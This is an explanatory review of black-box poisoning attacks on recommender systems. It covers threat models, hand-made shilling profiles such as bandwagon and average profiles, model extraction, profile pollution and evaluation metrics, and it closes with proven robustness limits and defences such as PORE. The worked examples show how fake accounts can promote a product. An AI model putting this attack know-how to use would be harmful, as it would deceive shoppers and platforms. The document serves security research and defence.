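# Black-box attacks on recommender systems: how robustness has been studied and how practical the attacks are

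## How recommenders learn, and what an outside attacker can see and do

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for each user from a catalogue too large to browse, such as the products on a shopping site, the videos on a streaming service or the stories in a news app. Most recommenders draw on records of what people have clicked, watched, rated or bought. Anyone who can open an account can add to those records, so people who want to sell something or hurt a competitor can influence what strangers are recommended. A black-box attack is an outsider's attempt to do this without knowing the platform's algorithm or its trained parameters. Researchers study these attacks mainly by running them against models they have trained themselves on public datasets, and how far the results carry over to a working platform is an open question.

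### From a table of purchases to a list

The classic technique is collaborative filtering. *Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Recommendation Algorithms* (Sarwar, Karypis and colleagues, 2001) describes its basic form, in which the system keeps a table of users and items, finds a customer's "neighbours" (users whose past choices resemble the customer's) and recommends what the neighbours liked and the customer has not yet bought. The table may contain star ratings or, more often now, only a record that an interaction took place. *Item Recommendation from Implicit Feedback* (Rendle, 2021) points out that in such records a purchase is weak evidence of liking, and a blank may mean that the user dislikes the item or has never come across it. The blanks also include the items that the system should recommend.

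Suppose a camping shop has five customers and five products. A 1 marks a purchase. The last row is an account that an attacker will add.

| | Tent | Stove | Lamp | Rope | Flask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | | | |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Cleo | 1 | | 1 | | |
| Dan | | 1 | | 1 | |
| Eva | | | | 1 | 1 |
| *Fake profile* | 1 | 1 | | | 1 |

To recommend something to Ana, the shop first measures how similar she is to everyone else. A common measure is the cosine, which for a table of ones and blanks is the number of items two people share, divided by the square root of the product of their purchase counts. Ana and Ben share two items, so their similarity is 2/√(2×3), or 0.82. Ana shares one item with Cleo and one with Dan, so her similarity to each is 1/√(2×2), or 0.50. She shares nothing with Eva, so their similarity is zero. The shop then scores each product that Ana lacks by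 adding up the similarities of the people who bought it. The lamp gets 0.82 from Ben and 0.50 from Cleo, for a total of 1.32. The rope gets 0.50 from Dan and nothing from Eva. The flask gets zero. If the shop shows the top two products and leaves out anything that scores zero, Ana sees the lamp and then the rope.

Now the maker of the flask opens one account and buys a tent, a stove and a flask. This fake profile shares two items with Ana, so its similarity to her is 0.82, and the flask's score rises from zero to 0.82. It passes the rope, and Ana's list becomes lamp and flask. The same three purchases reach the other customers too (Eva drops out of the comparison because she already owns a flask):

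| | Top two before | Top two after |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | lamp, rope | lamp, flask |
| Ben | rope | flask, rope |
| Cleo | stove | stove, flask |
| Dan | tent, flask | tent, flask |

The attack's effect depends heavily on which other products the fake account buys. Most of the customers have tents and stoves in common, and the attacker either knew that or guessed correctly. If the account had bought a rope and a flask to imitate Eva, the flask would have moved to the top of Dan's list and appeared on no one else's.

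The example shows the mechanism but exaggerates the attacker's influence, since one fake account among five customers is a very large share. It also understates how sparse real tables are. Sarwar and colleagues note that on large shopping sites even active users may have bought well under 1% of the catalogue. With so little data behind most items, a few coordinated purchases can plausibly affect an obscure product more than a bestseller.

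Later systems replace the direct comparison of customers with a trained model. In matrix factorisation, as Rendle sets it out, every user *u* and every item *i* has a vector of *d* numbers, and the item's score for that user is the dot product of the two vectors. Training adjusts the numbers until the items a user chose tend to score above the items the user did not choose. Fake purchases therefore have no effect until the operator next trains the model, whereas in the camping shop they count as soon as the shop recomputes its similarities. A user who was absent from the training data has no vector.

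Sequential recommenders instead take a user's actions in order and predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, built a widely used example, SASRec, which weights each earlier item by its relevance to the next choice and then scores the whole catalogue. SASRec has no stored vector for each user. Kang and McAuley tried adding one and found no improvement, presumably because the history already contains what the model needs. Two consequences matter for attacks: a sequential model can produce a list for a history it has never processed before, including an invented one, and a single new action at the end of a history can change the list immediately.

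### What robustness means

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, define robustness as the ability to give stable recommendations when part of the data is damaged. Their formal version compares two training runs. Write P(D) for the model's performance on test data after training on data D, and Δ for a change to the training data. The system is robust if

|P(D) − P(D + Δ)| ≤ ε for every Δ of size at most δ,

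where the analyst chooses both the tolerated loss ε and the size δ of the damage. The damage may be innocent, such as an accidental click or a present bought for someone with other tastes, or it may be malicious. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) draws the same line between non-adversarial and adversarial robustness, and proposes measuring the adversarial kind by comparing performance before and after an attack.

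Comparing overall performance can miss the attacks that matter most to a seller. If fake profiles lift one product to tenth place on every user's list of ten, each list loses only its former tenth item. Measured accuracy then falls only for the few users who wanted that item, even though the product now appears in every user's list. From here on, robustness means how little the recommendations change when the data contain errors or fake behaviour, and the position of the attacked item counts as much as overall accuracy.

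Zhang and colleagues limit their survey to changes in the training data because, they argue, collaborative filtering cannot serve new users or items until the operator updates the model. This fairly describes matrix factorisation but omits what can happen to a sequential model between training runs.

### The attacker's goal, knowledge and means

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, which covers what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and where the attack enters the system. The most common goal is promotion, getting the target item onto as many lists as possible. Demotion is the reverse. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2022) calls these "push" and "nuke" attacks, and adds the untargeted attack, which aims to make the recommendations worse for everyone. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (Wang, Yu and colleagues,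 2024) attributes promotion and demotion to individual vendors, and general degradation to competitors of the platform. The goals overlap in practice because a list has a fixed length, so the flask could enter Ana's top two only by pushing out the rope.

Attacks are classified by how much the attacker knows, but researchers use the terms inconsistently. A white-box attacker knows the target model and its data fully, and a gray-box attacker knows them in part. A black-box attacker does not know the algorithm or the parameters, but researchers disagree about whether it can have the data. *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang and Chen, 2024) uses a strict definition in which the attacker knows nothing about the training data either, while other work gives a "black-box" attacker some or all of the platform's interaction records. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential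 Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker no training data, parameters or popularity figures, but in its main setting the attacker knows the target's architecture, for instance that it is a transformer. The paper also tests cases in which the attacker's model has a different architecture. The label "black-box" is therefore not enough to tell what an attacker knows, and each experiment has to be checked separately.

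Zhang and Chen argue that an outsider can see much less on a real platform than many papers suppose. YouTube, TikTok and most news sites either hide other people's histories or let users hide them. On Amazon, a visitor can see that a person reviewed a product, but not what else that person bought or who all the product's buyers were. Crawling the site for such traces is possible but very slow, and the quality of the resulting dataset is uncertain. The attacker can see the catalogue and the recommendations that the platform makes to accounts the attacker controls. Anything else has to come from outside the platform, such as descriptions and attributes of items or the histories of users on another platform that sells the same goods.

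An attacker's resources are accounts, actions per account, and queries. In *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2020) give the attacker a fixed budget of profiles and also shorten the profiles, since each additional interaction uses more of the attacker's resources. In a query, the attacker submits a history to the system and reads the list it returns. Yue and colleagues count each history as one unit of the query budget. In their main experiment testing a defence against this kind of querying, Zhang and Chen allowed the attacker 3,000 histories and returned 100 ranked items for each.

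Papers usually state the number of fake accounts in an attack as a poisoning ratio, which is their share of the platform's users. Ge and colleagues put the typical size of an attack at 1% to 15% of profiles. The number of accounts this requires depends on the size of the platform. MovieLens-1M, a widely used film-rating dataset, has 6,040 users, so 1% is 60 accounts. In the version of the Steam games dataset that Zhang and Chen use, which has 334,542 users, 1% is more than 3,300. On a shop with 100 million customers, it would be a million. Even a small percentage may therefore require more accounts than an attacker can create, especially as the accounts must also escape detection, which Wang and colleagues list as a constraint alongside knowledge and cost.

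### Four points of entry

In data poisoning, an attacker adds fake profiles that take effect when the operator next trains the model. Wang and colleagues write it as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the platform trains its model on the real and fake data together to find the parameters that minimise its own error. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the fake data so that the trained model serves the attacker's goal as well as possible. Evaluating each candidate set of fake profiles therefore requires a new training run. Nobody outside the platform can order such runs on the target, so attackers commonly work on a surrogate model of their own and hope for transfer, meaning that what works on the surrogate also works on the target.

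Injection without retraining also adds fake profiles, but the system's parameters stay fixed. It can succeed only if the system uses current interactions when it makes recommendations, as the camping shop does when it looks up neighbours. Some papers classify this as "evasion", a term Ge and colleagues use for attacks that happen after training and don't change the trained model.

In profile pollution, the attacker adds actions to a real user's history to change that user's recommendations, without creating fake accounts. For sequential models, Yue and colleagues define the task as finding the items *z* that, when appended to a history *x*, give the target item the greatest exposure in the model's output. The attack works without retraining the model. The attacker needs access to the victim's account or browser, and Yue and colleagues assume malware that can add interactions on the user's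 behalf, leaving the details to cybersecurity. The attack affects only users whose histories the attacker can reach.

Model extraction helps an attacker prepare the other attacks. The attacker sends invented histories to the target model, collects the ranked lists it returns, and trains a surrogate to reproduce them. Because the platform returns an order and no scores, Yue and colleagues train the surrogate on comparisons, so that it scores each item on a returned list above the one below it, and listed items above items drawn at random from the catalogue. Extraction by itself doesn't change anyone's recommendations, but it gives the attacker a model to inspect freely and use to design a poisoning or pollution attack. It requires a target that accepts histories it has not seen before, which is why work on extraction has concentrated on sequential recommenders.

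Attackers can also alter an item's description or pictures instead of manipulating interactions. Any seller can do this if the platform's recommender uses that content.

### How to read the scores

Two measures recur in nearly every experiment. One is the hit ratio, HR@k, which is the share of users whose top *k* recommendations contain a given item. Accuracy tests use a different item for each user. Kang and McAuley, for example, hold back the last action in each user's history and check whether the model would have recommended that item. Attack tests use the same target item for everyone. In the camping shop example, one of the four customers without a flask had the flask in their top two recommendations before the attack, so HR@2 was 0.25. After the attack, all four did, so HR@2 was 1.

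An attacker on a live platform cannot see every user's list, so they have to estimate this share from spy users, which are accounts used to read recommendations. Fan and colleagues average the hits over a set of "pretend users" that the attacker planted beforehand, and *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (2022) does the same. The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely these accounts resemble real users.

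The second measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain or NDCG@k, also depends on the item's position. For a single item, a user contributes 1/log₂(*r* + 1) if the item is at rank *r* within the top *k*, and zero otherwise. First place is worth 1, second place 0.63, and tenth place 0.29. When each user has several relevant items, Rendle adds up these values and divides by the highest possible total. Before the attack, only Dan had the flask, in second place, so NDCG@2 was 0.63/4 = 0.16. Afterwards, Ben had it first and the other three had it second, which gives (1 + 3×0.63)/4 = 0.72. An attack that moved an item from tenth place to first for every user would leave HR@10 unchanged but more than triple NDCG@10.

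Such figures may not be comparable across papers. *Quality Metrics in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares software libraries and finds that they use the same names for different versions of common measures, including a hit rate that can exceed 1.

The choice of which items to rank can mislead readers even more. Scoring a whole catalogue for every user takes time, so many papers, including Kang and McAuley's, rank the item in question against only 100 others drawn at random. An item with no advantage over a random one is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places, so it reaches the top 20 with probability 20/101, about 0.198, and the top 10 with probability 0.099. On the full MovieLens-1M catalogue of 3,416 films, its chance of reaching the top 20 is 0.006. A reported HR@20 of 0.2 is therefore close to chance if the researchers ranked the item against 100 random others, but far above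 chance if they ranked it against the full catalogue.

Sampling also makes mediocre positions look good. A film ranked 342nd of the 3,416 has about a tenth of the catalogue ahead of it, so among 100 random films about ten will rank higher and it will come out around 11th. It scores a hit in the sampled top 20 almost every time, although few users would scroll far enough to see it in the full ranking. Kang and McAuley's results give an idea of the size of the effect. A baseline that ranks films purely by popularity reached a sampled HR@10 of 0.43 on MovieLens-1M, against 0.82 for SASRec.

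Sampled scores can also rank methods in the wrong order. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a proof by Krichene and Rendle that one recommender may beat another on sampled recall or NDCG but lose to it on the exact measure. The experiments in *Revisiting Alternative Experimental Settings for Evaluating Top-N Item Recommendation Algorithms* (2020) support this, though sampled and exact results agree more closely as the sample grows. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) gives both kinds of score, including the sampled ones for comparison with earlier work, and Zhang and Chen rank all items to avoid the bias. For attacks, it is safest to compare a sampled hit ratio with both the chance level and the target item's score before the attack, since an unpopular target may well start below a chance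 level of 0.198.

### The claim that most black-box attacks are impractical

Zhang and Chen review five black-box attacks and conclude that they are impractical in real-world settings because they require outside knowledge, retraining of the target model, or both. They argue that good outside knowledge may not be available and that retraining the target model is "simply impossible for the attacker". They exempt model extraction, which they consider more practical. The question is whether the published experiments and the evidence from live platforms support their claim.

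## How surveys describe the field and its usual attacker

Zhang and Chen based their conclusion on five attacks. Surveys of the field cover dozens more and describe what researchers usually assume about an attacker's knowledge and resources. They also cover a large body of robustness research that involves no attacker.

### Accidents and attacks

In a survey published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in January 2026, Zhang and colleagues divide the field by whether the damage to the data is malicious or innocent, and they call innocent damage natural noise. Natural noise would also include wrong personal details and mislabelled items, but they found little research on either.

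Researchers disagree about what else belongs under robustness. *Towards Robust Recommendation* includes sparse and imbalanced data, whereas Zhang and colleagues leave out papers that deal only with sparsity or bias, because they reserve the term for damaged data. *Are We Really Making Recommendations Robust?* (2025) counts as noise both accidental clicks and position bias, the tendency to click on items near the top of a list. *A Survey on Robust Sequential Recommendation* (2026), a preprint, adds a problem specific to sequential models, whose designers assume that a user's history fits the user's next action, though often it does not.

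Shifting tastes also make defence harder. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Manipulating Recommender Systems* that seasons and fashions change what real people do, so a detector that looks for unusual behaviour will sometimes flag a real customer as fake.

Researchers measure the effects of noise and attacks differently. To study noise, they corrupt part of the training data, retrain the model and report the change in accuracy as a share of its accuracy on clean data. To study an attack, they track the target item's score. According to Zhang and colleagues, the target is commonly an unpopular item whose score starts near zero, and some papers then report only the score after the attack.

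Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of damage on SASRec, using MIND, a dataset of news reading. Random misclicks at a rate of 10% lowered NDCG@20 by 16%. A bandwagon attack, one of the simple kinds explained below, lowered it by about 2.5%. The two disturbances were not equal in size, so these results cannot be used to judge which is more dangerous. They do illustrate that accuracy is a poor measure of an attack's effect. For about 39% of users, the item ranked first after the bandwagon attack had not been in their top 50 before it. Retraining may account for part of that, since two training runs rarely produce identical lists, but the change is still far larger than a 2.5% loss of accuracy would suggest.

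### Hand-made profiles

*Towards Robust Recommendation* credits O'Mahony and colleagues with the first discussion of attacks on collaborative filtering, in 2002, and the first formal definitions, in 2004. Nguyen and colleagues instead credit Lam and Riedl with the first formal definition, also in 2004. The early attacks, called shilling, build fake profiles by fixed rules. Each profile gives the target item the highest possible rating (or the lowest, to demote it) and rates some other items, called fillers, so that the account looks like a real user with neighbours. Attackers usually set the number of fillers to the average for the dataset.

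The table shows one profile of each of the three best-known kinds, on an invented film site where ratings run from 1 to 5 and average 3.5 overall.

| | Hit film | Western | Thriller | Horror sequel | Target film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Site average* | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Random profile | | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Average profile | | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Bandwagon profile | 4 | | 3 | 4 | 5 |

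For a random profile, the attacker picks fillers at random and draws their ratings from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of all ratings on the site. An average profile also uses random fillers, but each rating comes from that film's own distribution, so a well-liked western might get a 4 and a poorly rated horror sequel a 2. A bandwagon profile includes at least one very popular film, which gives the fake account something in common with many real ones. *Towards Robust Recommendation* describes a version in which the ratings come from the site-wide distribution, as in the random profile.

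These profiles require different amounts of knowledge. To build a random profile, an attacker needs two numbers for the whole site. A bandwagon profile requires those plus the names of a few hits, which anyone can guess. An average profile requires two numbers for every film it rates. Where a platform records only clicks or purchases, there are no ratings to imitate, so the attacker chooses only the items, and random and average profiles are the same. The fake customer in the camping shop had a bandwagon profile, since the tent and the stove were the shop's two bestsellers.

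Fake profiles built by a fixed method leave a statistical trace. One detection feature that Zhang and colleagues list takes the distance between each rating and the item's average, divides it by the number of ratings the item has, and averages the results over the profile. The random profile's filler ratings are 1.1, 1.0 and 2.1 stars from the site averages, and the average profile's are within 0.1. Both profiles rate the target film 2.5 stars above its average, and the division shrinks that gap only a little because few people have rated the film.

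An attack's success also depends on the target model. *Towards Robust Recommendation* reports that well-informed hand-made attacks can succeed against systems that compare users, while systems that compare items tend to be more resistant. Defences have also improved. When Zhang and colleagues tested the bandwagon attack on SASRec, LoRec, a detector that uses a language model's general knowledge, cut the target item's NDCG@20 by about 96%.

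### From recipes to optimisation

In 2016, Li and colleagues calculated which fake ratings to inject instead of following a fixed recipe. Their attacker knows that the target model is a matrix factorisation and has its parameters and data. The attacker can therefore work out how a small change in one fake rating would alter the trained model, and adjust the rating in whichever direction helps. Wang and colleagues describe the objective as a weighted sum of two aims, distorting predictions in general and promoting the target item. Fang and colleagues applied the same approach to graph-based recommenders in 2018. These white-box attacks are useful mainly as a worst case, since an outsider has none of the information they require.

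Researchers then began to relax the assumptions. In 2017 Yang and colleagues planted fake joint visits to pairs of items and worked out separate strategies for three levels of attacker knowledge. From 2019 others made fake profiles harder to detect by training one network to generate them and a second to tell them from real ones.

Around 2020, two ways of attacking a recommender without seeing its model took hold. Tang and colleagues optimised their fake profiles on a surrogate model. Others used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries sequences of clicks and receives a reward when the target item rises in the recommendations. The reward can come from the target model itself, as in PoisonRec, or from a simulated recommender, as in LOKI, by a different Zhang and colleagues (2020). LOKI also estimates the effect of each fake sample without retraining the simulator.

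By 2024 the targets had changed again, and Wang and colleagues include an attack on language-model recommenders that edits an item's text. A separate line of work attacks federated recommenders, which train on users' own devices. *Spattack* (Yan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) does this by uploading false model updates.

Newer methods have not replaced the older ones for testing. Zhang and colleagues used the bandwagon attack in their own experiments, about two decades after it was invented. The literature on learned attacks, however, is young. Of the 31 entries in Nguyen and colleagues' catalogue, 24 are labelled "AI-based", and only one, Lam and Riedl's, dates from before 2016.

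### How the surveys sort attacks

*Towards Robust Recommendation* has the simplest classification, sorting attacks by what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and which technique produces the profiles. Nguyen and colleagues use five dimensions, adding the attacker's capabilities (how many fake users, how many ratings each) and the attack's long-term impact. *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, January 2024) groups papers by whether they study a particular component of the recommender, a particular attack goal, or what an attacker can still do under constraints.

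| Survey | Sorts attacks by | What a black-box attacker lacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Robust Recommendation* | goal, knowledge, technique | the model's structure and parameters |
| Nguyen and colleagues | goal, knowledge, impact, capabilities, approach | the model's structure and parameters, and users' past behaviour |
| Wang, Gao and colleagues | component, goal, constraints | the model, and all but limited interaction data |

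The category on constraints is the most useful for judging practicality, because it separates limits on the attacker's knowledge from limits on resources and from the need to avoid detection. These can vary independently. For example, an attacker with a complete copy of the platform's records may still be able to run only a few accounts. Among the work on limited resources, Wang, Gao and colleagues describe an attack by Huang and Li (2023) that uses a single fake user. The group's June survey, by Wang, Yu and colleagues, keeps the distinction and counts queries to the platform as a resource alongside fake accounts. Nguyen and colleagues classify stealth as part of an attack's impact, which obscures how the need for stealth also limits what the attacker can do.

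Sorting papers into categories is partly a matter of judgement. Nguyen and colleagues' catalogue lists the 2020 and 2022 versions of LOKI in different categories, one under attacks that work regardless of the target's algorithm and the other under attacks designed for a specific type of recommender.

A more serious gap is that none of these classifications has a category for how many times the target model must retrain before the attack succeeds, which is half of Zhang and Chen's objection. The tables in these surveys therefore don't distinguish an attack that needs one scheduled retraining from an attack that needs hundreds on demand.

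### What "black-box" leaves open

The distinction in the last column of the table affects whether an attack such as LOKI counts as black-box. *Towards Robust Recommendation* calls LOKI a black-box attack and marks it, in its summary of methods, as using the target platform's data. Nguyen and colleagues also call LOKI a black-box attack, although their definition excludes attackers who hold users' histories. Before giving that definition, they use the term more loosely, arguing that because recommenders are black boxes, attackers must usually work from the training data alone, and often from only a small part of it.

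Surveys also define "gray-box" inconsistently. *Towards Robust Recommendation* uses the term for attacks in which the attacker knows the algorithm but not the parameters. Nguyen and colleagues use it for limited knowledge in general, and their description mostly concerns the attacker's ability to inject a limited number of users.

Attacks described as using "the target's data" can need very different data. The summary in *Towards Robust Recommendation* puts the random attack, which needs a mean and a standard deviation, in the same category as Li and colleagues' attack, which needs the rating table. Many shops show a product's average rating on its page, but no shop publishes its customers' purchase histories.

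Because the labels vary so much, the surveys' totals for black-box attacks do not show how many are practical. Nguyen and colleagues classify roughly equal numbers of the attacks in their catalogue as white-box, gray-box and black-box, counting some at more than one level. This does not mean that a third of published attacks work without the platform's data.

### The usual attacker, and the limits of a survey

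Despite these disagreements, the surveys agree fairly well on the typical study. The attacker wants to promote or demote particular items. Every attack in Nguyen and colleagues' catalogue can do this, and only a small share are also studied as a way to make the whole system worse. The attacker adds fake users with fake ratings. Nearly two-thirds of the studies measure success with the hit ratio. More than two-thirds use MovieLens, and about half use data from Amazon's product categories.

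Wang, Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 48 papers on attacks and 46 on defences, conclude that researchers generally assume a stronger attacker than is realistic. They point out that studies often allow fake users equal to 1% of the dataset, which would be expensive, and let the attacker scrape training data although platforms have strict measures to detect scraping. Their conclusion supports part of Zhang and Chen's verdict from a wider reading of the literature, but it is a judgement, and they do not estimate what an attack would cost.

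The results of different studies are also hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues counted more than 50 datasets in papers on robustness, and nearly half of them appear in only one paper. Some researchers also test on their own samples from larger datasets, which makes their experiments hard to repeat. Two of the survey teams have released software that runs many attacks and recommenders under the same conditions. ShillingREC accompanies *Towards Robust Recommendation*, and ARLib, which includes 15 attacks, accompanies the survey by Wang, Gao and colleagues. Researchers can use such libraries to find which attack does best on a given dataset, but the dataset still won't behave like a real shop.

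A survey cannot establish whether an attack would work on a real service, because it is limited by the conditions of the experiments it collects. In most of those experiments, the researcher acts as both attacker and platform, and can retrain the target at will on a fixed set of old records. The selection of papers may also make the attacks look more effective than they are. Nguyen and colleagues concentrated on leading conferences, where a paper about a failed attack is presumably harder to publish.

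Several surveys cite press reports to show that the threat is real. Zhang and colleagues, for example, mention a 2018 *New York Times* article on the trade in fake YouTube views. The trade is good evidence that people will pay for fake activity, but it doesn't show that the activity changed anyone's recommendations or that the sellers used methods like those in the research literature.

Wang, Gao and colleagues identify two further gaps. Most studies measure an attack's effect immediately after the injection, but a working platform keeps collecting genuine data and updating its model, which may dilute the fake profiles over time. The field also has little theory relating the amount of fake data to the effect it can have, so researchers have had to rely largely on trial and error.

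## Theory: proven limits on what fake profiles can change

Existing theorems limit how much damage an attacker could do with a given number of fake profiles, even if the attacker has read every genuine profile and knows the algorithm in full. Any such limit also applies to an outsider who can see only the catalogue, but it may be far higher than the damage the outsider could do.

### Neighbours and averages

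Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, compared two ways of using other people's ratings. One is the nearest-neighbour method of the camping shop. The other, which they call linear, uses the whole table to estimate how common each combination of tastes is, and then narrows down which combination fits a particular user as that user rates more products. The method is linear because pooling two sets of profiles gives the weighted average of what it would learn from each set alone. If a fraction *r* of the profiles are fake, the system learns

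(1 − r) × (honest distribution) + r × (fake distribution).

To measure distortion, Yan and Van Roy compare the system's prediction for each product with and without the fake profiles. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Averaged over the first *n* products that a user rates, they prove that

distortion ≤ (1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r)).

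If P is the honest distribution and Q the fake one, the system gives any set of ratings *x* the probability (1 − r)P(x) + rQ(x), which is never less than (1 − r)P(x), whatever Q the attacker chose. Fake profiles can therefore make a genuine user's ratings look less likely by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r). The logarithm of this factor is a sum with one term per product, and the sum is at most ln(1/(1 − r)) however many products the user rates. The average over *n* products is therefore at most ln(1/(1 − r))/*n*. Intuitively, each new rating from a genuine user is evidence that the fake profiles predict this user badly, so the system gives those profiles less weight.

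With 10% of profiles fake, the total is 0.105. Yan and Van Roy apply this to a system that predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time. They calculate that the system will still be right 75% of the time if the operator requires 21 ratings from each new user before recommending anything.

The bound limits average distortion, but a seller promoting one product cares about that product's rating, and the bound allows all the distortion to fall on it. With 10% fake profiles, the product's predicted rating could then move by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, or almost a full star on a five-star scale. With 1%, it could still move by about a quarter of a star. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that they give no guarantee for any individual product. They chose the average because an operator does not know how many manipulators there are or what they want.

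Nearest-neighbour methods lack even the average guarantee. Yan and Van Roy show this with a case in which all honest users like the odd-numbered products and dislike the even-numbered ones, but each has rated only some of them. For every honest profile, the attacker creates a copy that keeps the genuine ratings and fills the blanks with the opposite of the honest users' opinions. When the system predicts a new user's opinion of the next odd-numbered product, a third of the neighbours it uses are honest profiles, a third are fakes with a copied genuine rating of that product, and a third are fakes with an invented one. The prediction is therefore 2/3 when it should be 1. More ratings from the user don't help, because each copy remains as similar to the user as the profile it came from. The typical error stays at 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, whereas a linear method with the same share of fakes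 would be guaranteed an average error below that after seven ratings.

This attacker supplies half of the data and has seen all the rest, so the example proves only that the guarantee can fail. Yan and Van Roy also tried a less contrived attack on real ratings from Netflix. They used training data covering 4,000 users and 500 films, and added enough fake profiles to make up 10%, 30% or 50% of the total. Each fake profile gave the highest rating to the same 250 films and otherwise resembled the average profile described earlier. Distortion far exceeded the theoretical limit for the nearest-neighbour method, but stayed below it for a linear method and an approximately linear one. It fell for all three as users' histories grew. The two robust methods were reasonably accurate, though not competitive with Netflix's own system.

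The theorem covers few of the recommenders studied in the rest of the literature. Matrix factorisation and SASRec are not linear in this sense, because each profile in the training data can change parameters that affect every user. Yan and Van Roy extend the result to methods that become linear as the data grow, but there they assume that the fake profiles are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which excludes an attacker who tailors each profile to the others.

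### Making each account earn its influence

*The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) limits how far each account can move the system's predictions for other users. Resnick and Sami summarise the method in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008). Suppose an account rates a film before Ana does. The system records how far that rating moved its prediction for her. When Ana rates the film, the system can check whether the account made the prediction better or worse, and by how much. An account that has improved predictions can move later ones further, and one that has made them worse loses influence.

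Under the rule, an account's next rating can do no more harm than the good the account has already done, plus a small starting allowance of *c*/*n*. *n* is the largest number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and *c* is the total damage the operator will accept from them. Each account can therefore do at most *c*/*n* of net damage, so *n* accounts together can do at most *c*. Resnick and Sami call a system with this property (*n*, *c*)-robust. The limit holds however many raters are honest.

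The system has to ignore part of what honest newcomers contribute because it cannot yet distinguish them from attackers. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*). To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose for simplicity that each accurate rating doubles an account's allowance and that the operator sets *c* at 1. If the operator prepares for 1,000 fake accounts, a newcomer starts with an allowance of 0.001 and needs about ten accurate ratings to reach 1. If the operator prepares for a million, the newcomer needs about twenty.

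The twenty ratings have to be on items that Ana later rates too, and in the sparse rating tables typical of large shops, most pairs of customers will never have that many items in common. The loss could be smaller if the system tracked influence over a group of users who receive the same recommendations, which Resnick and Sami allow, but those recommendations would be less personal.

No method can avoid this loss of information entirely. *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* (2008) proves that any (*n*, *c*)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard an amount of information from each honest rater that also grows with log(*n*/*c*). The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Some of them will be right several times in a row by luck, and the system needs many ratings to distinguish them from knowledgeable raters. No useful recommender can therefore be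 robust against an unlimited number of fake accounts, since it would have to ignore everyone.

Two kinds of manipulation remain possible under the limiter. In the first, an attacker rates a hundred ordinary films accurately to build up credit, then uses that credit to promote one bad film. The attacker's net damage stays within the limit because the earlier ratings were useful, but the bad film is still promoted. The second is possible because the system measures harm only by the immediate change in a prediction, while a rating can also distort predictions about later items. Resnick and Sami consider this a serious risk because anyone who knows a standard algorithm can work out such effects in advance.

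*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proves a related limit for communities whose members repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. Each member's worst-case loss does not depend on the size of the community. The theorem is about reputation, so it does not cover lists of recommended products.

### Letting many recommenders vote

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents a more recent approach that works with any recommendation algorithm. It trains many recommenders on small random subsets of users and combines their recommendations by voting. If there are only a few fake profiles, many of the subsets will contain none, so the attacker has no influence over those votes.

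MovieLens-1M has 6,040 genuine users, so an attacker who adds 10 fake profiles brings the total to 6,050. If the system draws 300 users at random, it leaves out 5,750. The chance that the first fake is left out is 5,750/6,050. Given that, the chance for the second is 5,749/6,049, and so on. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.60, so about 60% of subsets contain no fake profiles. With 60 fake profiles, only about 5% do.

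Each recommender votes only on films for users in its own subset, because many algorithms cannot make recommendations for anyone else. By default, it votes for one film per user, and the ten films with the most votes become that user's list. Suppose 1,000 subsets contain Ana and the data includes 10 fake profiles. About 600 of those subsets will have no fake profiles in them, and PORE's guarantee assumes the worst case for the other 400, in which the attacker fully controls their votes.

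Suppose a film gets votes from 30% of the clean subsets, or 180 votes. To push it off the list, the attacker would have to get ten other films above 180 votes each. That would take more than 1,800 votes, and there are only 1,000, so the film stays on the list whatever the fake profiles contain. But if the clean subsets' votes are split evenly among ten films, each film gets 60. The attacker can then remove one of them with 70 votes, by giving one extra vote to each of the other nine and 61 to a film outside the ten.

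The general test applies the same reasoning to several films at once. Suppose the operator wants to guarantee that at least *r* films from a chosen set stay on a list of *N*. To leave fewer than *r*, the attacker must fill at least *N* − *r* + 1 places with films from outside the set. PORE finds the largest *r* for which the contaminated votes are too few to do that. It repeats the calculation for every user, so people whose subsets largely agree get stronger guarantees than those whose subsets are divided.

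There are too many possible subsets to train a recommender on each, so Jia and colleagues train 100,000 recommenders by default and use confidence intervals to account for sampling error. With their settings, the probability that even one user's guarantee is wrong is at most 0.1%.

The guarantee depends heavily on the size of the subsets. The table gives the chance of drawing a clean subset from MovieLens-1M, and its last column shows where the guarantee ends for a list of ten films. Beyond that point, the attacker could displace even a film recommended from every clean subset.

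| Users per subset | Clean with 10 fakes | Clean with 60 fakes | Most fakes with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.13 | about 70 |
| 300 | 0.60 | 0.05 | about 47 |
| 500 | 0.42 | 0.006 | about 27 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | below 0.001 | about 13 |

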